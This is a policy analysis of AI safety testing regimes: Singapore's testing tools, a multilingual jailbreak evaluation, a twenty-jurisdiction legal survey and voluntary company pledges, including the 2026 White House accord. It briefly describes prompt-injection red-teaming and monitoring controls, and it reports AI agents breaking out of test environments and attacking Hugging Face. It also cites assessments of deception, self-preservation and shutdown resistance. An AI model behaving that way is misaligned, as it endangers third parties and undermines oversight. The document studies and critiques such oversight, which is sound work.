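| AI Verify | An AI system and how a company manages it | Runs technical tests and checks the company's records against a list of principles |
| Project Moonshot | A large language model, or an application built on one | Connects the model, runs sets of benchmark questions and tries attack prompts |
| Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications (2026) | A finished application | Chooses the risks that matter for this product, then tests for them |

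Suppose a Singaporean hospital wants software that summarises doctors' notes. Its staff could use Moonshot to compare three models on medical questions and test how vulnerable each is to hostile prompts. This would help them choose a model, but it wouldn't show whether the finished product is safe, because the hospital will add its own instructions, filters and patient records.

The starter kit is for that later stage. A 2025 draft listed four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. A tester might give the software 200 sets of notes and count how many summaries mention a drug that no doctor prescribed. The tester could then hide an instruction in one patient's notes to see if the software reveals another patient's diagnosis.

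Companies use these tools by choice. In a 2025 pilot, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation matched 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation used lessons from the pilot to write the starter kit. As with Spain's sandbox, companies tried out the advice before the government finished it.

Schwab and colleagues regard AI Verify as one of very few government toolkits that list specific technical attacks. It also covers AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is unusual outside the EU. But no rule in the toolkit prevents a company from selling a product that does terribly in testing.

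The government may eventually ask for more, as its framework for generative AI proposes a baseline set of required safety tests and, later, a way to accredit testers. It also promised in its 2023 national strategy to test frontier models itself, the only firm commitment on evaluation that Schwab and colleagues found there. The framework covers systems based on whether they generate content, so it applies to a small image generator but not to a far more general system that doesn't generate content.

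### A joint test in ten languages

Government testers have their own network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its joint tests let a country with little access to frontier models contribute something big developers tend to lack, such as people who can judge answers in Malay or Swahili.

Singapore's institute led one of these exercises and published the results in June 2025. Testers from Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Kenya, France, the UK and the EU also took part. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two open-weight models in ten languages: English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another AI model and human speakers of each language both marked the answers.

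The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The AI marker's reliability also varied, and it sometimes disagreed with the human annotators. The marker's unreliability matters more for governments, because most large tests now depend on automatic marking. If a marker labels harmful answers in Telugu as harmless, a badly protected model gets a good score, and a government that can't read the answers can't detect the error.

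Divided evenly, the 6,000 prompts come to 120 for each combination of language and harm, which limits the precision of individual results. If a model handles 80% of those 120 safely, the standard error is about 3.7 percentage points, so a gap of five points between Korean and Japanese could easily be chance. Using the same questions in every language makes comparisons somewhat more precise, although a literal translation can make a dangerous request sound merely strange. The testers recommended translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for annotators.

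The two models are out of date, but red teamers had found the same weakness in a Llama model during an American exercise that NIST never reported. A developer that tests only in English would have missed this weakness.

春夏冬 (2026) reports in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* that 30 people from the Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes met on October 8 and 9, 2026, for their first joint technical workshop. The Korean side presented its work on red-teaming models that handle images as well as text, but the two institutes did not test a model together.

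### Twenty jurisdictions, provision by provision

Schwab and colleagues studied what such countries' rules require, using a sample of the EU and 19 countries or territories. Six are in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia), four in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland) and four in the Americas (Canada, Brazil, Peru and Chile). The others are Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The sample excludes the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, so its percentages don't describe those two countries.

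Between June 8 and July 30, 2026, five researchers searched official sources for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded who has to do what under each provision and whether the provision is law or only advice. When a complete search on one subject found nothing, they recorded that as a result too.

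The 101 documents reviewed contain 382 provisions, of which 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. The number of provisions a jurisdiction has is a poor guide to their legal force, as four countries show.

| Country | Provisions | In binding law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44 | 12 | 27% |
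| Japan | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| India | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | 50% |

Even the British figure overstates the number of relevant provisions, because all 12 binding provisions come from laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

Evaluation is the weakest area legally. Of the 136 provisions on it that the study found in 16 jurisdictions, only six are binding. Ninety allow or require the organisation to assess itself. Most of the 136 name a kind of test without specifying what counts as passing. Only two provisions, one European and one British, call for uplift studies.

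Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, and only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. In the other ten, an institute that finds a dangerous flaw can tell the developer, publish a report or inform a minister. An institute with good access and a cooperative developer can still get a flaw fixed that way, as the British institute has done, but it cannot force a developer that refuses to fix one.

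The 22% figure is useful for correcting the impression that these countries have regulated AI heavily, but the share of provisions that are binding is a poor way to rank them, because the researchers generally counted each section of a document as one provision. Suppose a country has one strict law with two relevant sections and a guide with eight. Its binding share is 20%. If it withdraws the guide, the share rises to 100%, although companies have no new duties and less help.

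The study also records what documents require without measuring how people respond. An unenforceable Japanese guideline may change behaviour more than a Korean duty that nobody will be fined for breaking this year.

### Does only the EU make developers evaluate?

The study's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Its chapter on evaluation contradicts this by counting Article 30 of the Korean Act as a binding provision that applies to the model's developer.

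The Korean text supports the abstract on this point. In the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) listing of the Act, the heading of Article 30 is "Support for verification and certification of safety and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence", while the headings of Articles 31 and 32 begin with "Obligation". Article 30 therefore looks like it offers help to companies that want a certificate. None of the researchers read Korean well, so they relied on machine translation checked by experts, which may have contributed to the confusion.

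South Korea's Article 32 is the more serious challenge to the abstract's claim that only the EU requires developers to carry out evaluations. The paper classifies Article 32 as risk assessment, which it treats as separate from evaluation, and the claim is correct on that definition. A Korean court could accept a developer's written assessment based on published research and expert opinion. The EU's Article 55 would also require that developer to conduct and document adversarial testing.

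The difference may be smaller in practice. It's hard to see how a company could honestly assess whether its newest model can break into a power grid without testing it on a similar task in a contained environment. If the minister rejected an assessment that contained no test results, Korea would in effect require testing. The EU is the only jurisdiction in the sample that expressly orders developers to test, but Korea also requires them to find out how dangerous their models are.

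### Countries that use powers they already have

Some governments have made testing compulsory without passing an AI law, by using authority they already had over banks or their own agencies.

In Australia, the state of New South Wales requires its agencies to follow an AI assessment framework. An agency must ask whether a system can be shut down without resisting, and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. A transport department, for example, must ask the same questions about its own software that AISI investigates in frontier models. It may struggle to answer them, since even specialists can't always tell whether a model is behaving well because it suspects a test, but asking will at least show the agency when its supplier doesn't know.

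The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects licensed banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The guidance isn't formally law, but a bank that ignored it would risk losing its licence.

Borrowed powers work quickly because the regulator already knows the companies, but these powers don't cover every AI risk. If a bank's AI model helps a customer plan a cyberattack on someone else, the bank may have had no data breach, outage or suspicious payment, so none of its usual reporting duties would apply.

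India's guidelines propose a national database where companies could report AI failures without fear of a penalty. Companies may well report more if they don't expect punishment, though those with the worst failures also have the most to lose from publicity. Canada is enlarging its AI safety institute, but one Canadian expert said the country's voluntary code has little influence because major frontier developers haven't signed it.

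### Should these countries regulate models at all?

Anton Leicht, an analyst who doubts that the EU can enforce its rules against American developers, thinks countries without a frontier developer should focus on how people use AI, because they can't license or tax the companies that build the models. South Korea's small fines and long grace period suggest that even the boldest of these governments sees this difficulty.

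Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these countries already do what Leicht recommends. The great majority of their rules concern purchasing, public services, online platforms and banks. The researchers don't consider this a failure, since governments may have good reasons to regulate the companies they can reach.

Their stronger argument is that rules on use can't replace rules on models. A developer's choice of training data and safeguards largely determines whether a model can produce sexual images of children. A country can punish people only after they make such images, and it will never catch them all. Testing models before release could prevent many of these images from being made.

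This argument shows that somebody should test the model, but not that every country should require its own test. If twenty governments each demanded a separate biology evaluation, they would waste the time of the few people able to run one. Small countries would do better to require companies selling to the state to show results from a good test done elsewhere, and to spend their own money on tests nobody else will run, such as those in their own languages.

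Relying on others has become riskier, however. In September 2026, Britain lost access to new models for 17 days at the White House's request, so Kenya can't count on getting any access. Countries that buy a lot of AI could protect themselves somewhat by agreeing on common purchasing conditions, because a developer would find it harder to ignore ten governments than one.

They could also pass findings to the EU's AI Office, the only evaluation body in the sample that can act on them. If Kenya's testers found that a model gave bomb-making instructions in Swahili, they could alert the Office, which can investigate models sold in Europe and demand new safeguards. The Office could not order the company to protect Kenyan users, but if the company fixed the flaw by retraining the model, it would have little reason to keep selling the old version in Kenya.

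## Company pledges and how they relate to mandates

Most governments can test an unreleased frontier model only if its developer lets them, so testing depends heavily on what developers have promised. The largest developers have made three main sets of promises about testing: to the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to President Trump in September 2026. None of these sets carries a penalty for breaking a promise. A study of the 2023 promises found that the average company had published evidence of keeping only about half of them.

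### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of the commitments' text. The first of the eight commitments was to red-team every major public release within scope, using independent experts as well as the company's own staff. The testers had to give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, tool use, models that copy themselves, and societal risks such as discrimination.

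Companies also promised to publish their safety evaluations and to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other.

The July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. If that frontier moves as companies release new models, a developer in second place could match the leader's most dangerous model without having to red-team its own. The September version mostly fixed this problem by comparing each new model with the same company's best one. Neither version specified how much testing was enough, so a company could argue that a few hours of testing by two outside experts met the requirement.

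In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including several that had not signed in 2023, such as Mistral AI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to assess its models' risks before release, considering outside evaluations where appropriate. Each also promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. That promise is much stronger than anything in the 2023 list, although each company chose its own thresholds.

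### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six executives signed a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed both earlier pledges but not this one.

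Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four steps that each company should take:

1. Run internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. Have an internal team check that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
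3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. Have an independent committee of the board receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the problems get fixed.

Suppose step 1 includes a program that should alert the company's staff whenever an agent under test contacts an outside server. In step 2, the internal team secretly makes such a connection and times the alert. The auditor repeats the exercise with connections the company didn't choose. If the alert takes three hours, the board committee hears about it and asks who is responsible for the repair.

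The example resembles events in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed tests in which their models had reached beyond the test environment. But the accord is less specific about testing than the 2023 commitments were. It doesn't require companies to red-team every major release, and an auditor could confirm, without attacking the model, that a company's monitoring works. Its main improvement is assigning responsibility inside the company, up to the board.

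The companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had already promised to, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

### The dates agreed on December 3

The accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on December 3, 2026, when they met the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

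| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that the company is following the accord |

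Companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need any minimum standards, so the auditor may at first have no standards to audit against. The board committee could meet on the day the standards take effect, before anyone has checked whether the company follows them. According to a Reuters report quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House's wording is that companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by then, so a company that misses this date will not clearly have broken its pledge.

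The audits themselves have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor on December 30 and receive the first report in 2028, when Illinois will require annual audits anyway.

The task force has limited means of making anyone act faster. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The administration does have other tools, such as export law, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

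### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on them. A company got a point only if material it had published by December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

The average score was 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple did worst, with four points (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

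Companies did poorly on the promises about testing. Red-teaming averaged 35%, much lower than the overall score.

| Promise | Companies that showed they had kept it |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 of 16 |
| External red-teaming | 8 of 16 |
| Red-teaming that covers all the listed dangers | 2 of 16 |
| Publishing safety evaluations | 5 of 16 |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |

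In the first two rows, Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI got a point for external red-teaming but none for internal red-teaming. It would be strange for a company to pay outsiders to attack its model without first testing it internally, so these companies probably did test their models and didn't publish the evidence. The companies had promised to publish only some of this information, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its pledge.

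Other features of the method raised scores. Companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking, and the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that undermined it.

The decimals also make the scores look more precise than they are. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6%. Since about half the answers were "yes", two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. The paper also gives the average for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another. Errors of this size are too small to explain the large gaps between companies, but they make a three-point difference between OpenAI and Anthropic meaningless.

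The study can't show whether the pledges changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories scored 69.0% on average and the eight that signed in September scored 44.6%, though both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven already worked in ways that fit the commitments. If so, the White House pledges mostly committed careful companies to things they would have done anyway. The researchers recommend that companies report, six months after a pledge, what they did about each promise and what they would not have done without the pledge.

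More recent evidence comes from a New York Times report, based on company emails and cited by Duball, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agent attacked Hugging Face. Executives had called for faster model testing, and the tests went ahead without appropriate security checks. Yet OpenAI had the best score in the study. A company can therefore lead its industry in publishing evidence about its testing and still test carelessly, and a rubric based on published documents can't detect that.

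### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also rewrite a pledge instead of breaking it. Anthropic's safety policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic had hoped that rivals and governments would adopt similar limits, but they mostly hadn't.

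The argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors. A promise to pause unilaterally has value only if the company keeps it when nobody else pauses. Anthropic withdrew its promise at about the time it became hard to keep, which is when outsiders most need a safety promise to hold.

California's SB 53, which had taken effect the month before, makes a large developer explain such a change but doesn't prevent it.

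### Access that a government could not demand

A pledge can give a government access that it has no legal right to demand. The 2023 signatories promised to work towards sharing information with governments, although no law entitled the US government to their unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI then signed testing agreements with the US institute in August 2024. Because of those agreements, Wang and colleagues gave only these two companies the point for sharing information with government.

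The example supports the idea only in part. The access came from separate agreements signed 13 months after the pledge, and the researchers found no such access from the other 14 companies that made the same pledge. More developers have signed agreements since then, including xAI, which never signed the 2023 commitments. The pledge may have made the agreements easier to ask for, but it wasn't enough to produce them.

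Voluntary access is also easy to lose, especially if a more powerful government objects. The UK's institute found this in September 2026, when the White House intervened.

### Guidance that gives a pledge its content

A pledge to red-team models means little until someone specifies how to do it. The 2023 commitments left the details to shared standards. Companies would join a forum to develop and adopt these standards, which could include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or later standards on red-teaming. If NIST had finished its red-teaming guidance, outsiders could have asked each signatory whether it followed the guidance, and the vague promise would have become fairly precise without a new law.

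All 16 companies joined the US institute's consortium and so got their point for belonging to a forum, but NIST never got past a second draft of the standard that the consortium was supposed to help them adopt. The Frontier Model Forum partly filled the gap with technical reports, written in consultation with its members, on how to put safety frameworks into practice. These reports are probably useful, since the members know the subject well, but they also let companies decide what their own promises mean.

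The 2026 accord has a similar gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might let a specialist firm attack its model for a month, while the other pays a firm to check that the right written policies exist.

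Government guidance could fix this quickly, because the companies have already promised the audits and only need to know what counts as one. But the administration may leave that to industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let the leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have such a body, which can fine or expel them because federal law requires them to belong and a government agency supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI developer that disliked its organisation's standards could resign and keep selling its products.

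### Laws that adopt a pledge

The 2023 signatories said they would keep their promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Laws have since taken over to some extent. In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. California then required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from January. The EU has gone further by requiring developers to test their models even if they don't sign its Code of Practice.

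Legislators find it much easier to require companies to publish safety frameworks when companies already have them. A developer that has published one since the Seoul summit cannot credibly argue that doing so is impossible. But the law may also copy the pledge's weaknesses. California's law, like the Seoul pledge, lets companies choose their own thresholds.

The 2026 accord, as quoted by the Associated Press, also suggests that its steps could become law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Zuckerberg told reporters after the meeting that "this is a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

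Microsoft, which signed voluntary testing commitments in 2023, now wants a law that goes beyond codifying them. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It argues that governments should build on the practices industry has developed but keep authority over the requirements. Microsoft has commercial reasons to favor a rule that would fall hardest on the developers of the most advanced models.

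### A pledge in place of a law

A pledge can also make a mandate less likely, by persuading politicians that they don't need to legislate. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On the day of the signing, one senator's objection stopped a bill that would have required government review of advanced models.

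The accord's suspicious timing doesn't show that it replaced a law, since Congress had already failed for years to pass one. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, told reporters that technology had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report and that consensus was "elusive", but both problems would have existed without the accord.

The accord hasn't stopped members of Congress from trying to legislate. Within about nine weeks, they had produced the SAFE AI Act draft and the MONITOR Act. Illinois has kept its audit law. So far, the accord seems to have given opponents of regulation an argument, but not a decisive one. That could change in 2027 if the companies meet all their deadlines and Congress has to decide whether a statute would add anything.

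Within about three months of the 2023 pledge, by contrast, Biden issued an executive order that made developers report their red-team results. Under the next president, a pledge from the same kind of companies to the same office took the place of a mandate. Whether a pledge leads to law probably depends less on its wording than on what the government of the day wants from it.

### Speed, expertise and cooperation

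The best argument for voluntary arrangements is that they are quick. The six companies agreed to hire auditors within 93 days of signing the accord, while Illinois passed its law in July 2026 and will not require an audit until 2028. But this comparison overstates the accord's speed, because the accord sets a deadline only for hiring auditors, not for the audits themselves.

Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and use one approach across countries with different laws. Companies can also pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk. A general promise leaves a firm free to investigate unexpected results, whereas the threat of a fine for every missed test gives it a reason to define its tests narrowly.

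Defenders also argue that only the developers understand their models. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. This argument was stronger in 2023, before CAISI and its British counterpart showed that outsiders can test these models. Governments still need the companies' help, especially with unfinished models and safeguards, but they can ask for it under a law too.

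In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but warns that it leaves other questions unanswered. Even some people who prefer voluntary rules evidently consider this set incomplete.

### The missing penalty

Nobody can fine a company for breaking any of these pledges. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the signatories to police each other, because "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong. The companies have some reason to watch each other, since one developer's disaster could lead to regulation of them all. But they also share an interest in keeping embarrassing findings quiet. Of the companies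 that disclosed break-ins by their own models, all but one could point to another that had already disclosed one.

Company pledges may have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, which could include falsely claiming to have kept a safety promise. Trump didn't mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, so a company might reasonably expect little enforcement from it for now. Private lawsuits may matter more. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and the plaintiffs argue that the agent's autonomy is no defence. A plaintiff in a negligence case could also cite a company's public promise, much as they could cite NIST's guidance.

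Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers will reduce the harm. Liability works without a regulator, but it usually applies after somebody has been hurt, while testing is supposed to happen before then.

### Auditors that companies choose

In Desai's example of how an audit could go wrong, a developer hires a firm, agrees on a narrow scope and gets a favourable report, which customers take as approval of the whole system. The firm may even have helped design the controls it is judging. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, use defined criteria, submit their work to outside review, and state what they left out.

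Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of audit and would gain from rules that keep out cheaper competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by another auditor, similarly argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from those who undercut them. Their financial interest doesn't make them wrong. An auditor that needs two extra weeks to attack a model will lose the contract to one that doesn't, unless the customer or a rule requires the attack.

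Investors find financial accounts useful even though companies choose their own auditors, and this is the usual argument for letting AI companies choose theirs. But financial auditors work to detailed standards, regulators can punish them, and shareholders can sue over false statements. AI auditors have little of this yet. The AICPA, the professional body for accountants in the United States, has started to build it with a certification firm called AIUC. They are combining SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai calls this promising but notes that a better method cannot guarantee an independent auditor.

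### How easily companies can withdraw

A company can leave a pledge by publishing a new document, as Anthropic did when it changed its policy in February 2026. It does not need a court's approval, and customers who relied on the old pledge receive no compensation.

Defenders of pledges can answer that mandates disappear too. Trump ended the duty to report red-team results with one signature, but nobody cancelled the companies' 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues point out that these commitments outlasted the executive order that was supposed to build on them. An executive order is therefore hardly more durable than a company's promise, and may be less so. A statute is harder to undo, because repealing one takes a legislative majority and usually a public argument.

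The 2023 commitments also survived partly because they required so little proof. A company that has stopped red-teaming for self-replication, for example, doesn't have to withdraw from the commitments, because it never agreed to show anyone the tests. The December deadlines are easier to check, since each of the six companies is due to name an auditor, write its standards and convene its board committee by February 2027. Outsiders will still know whether a company has done this only if the companies or the White House tell them.
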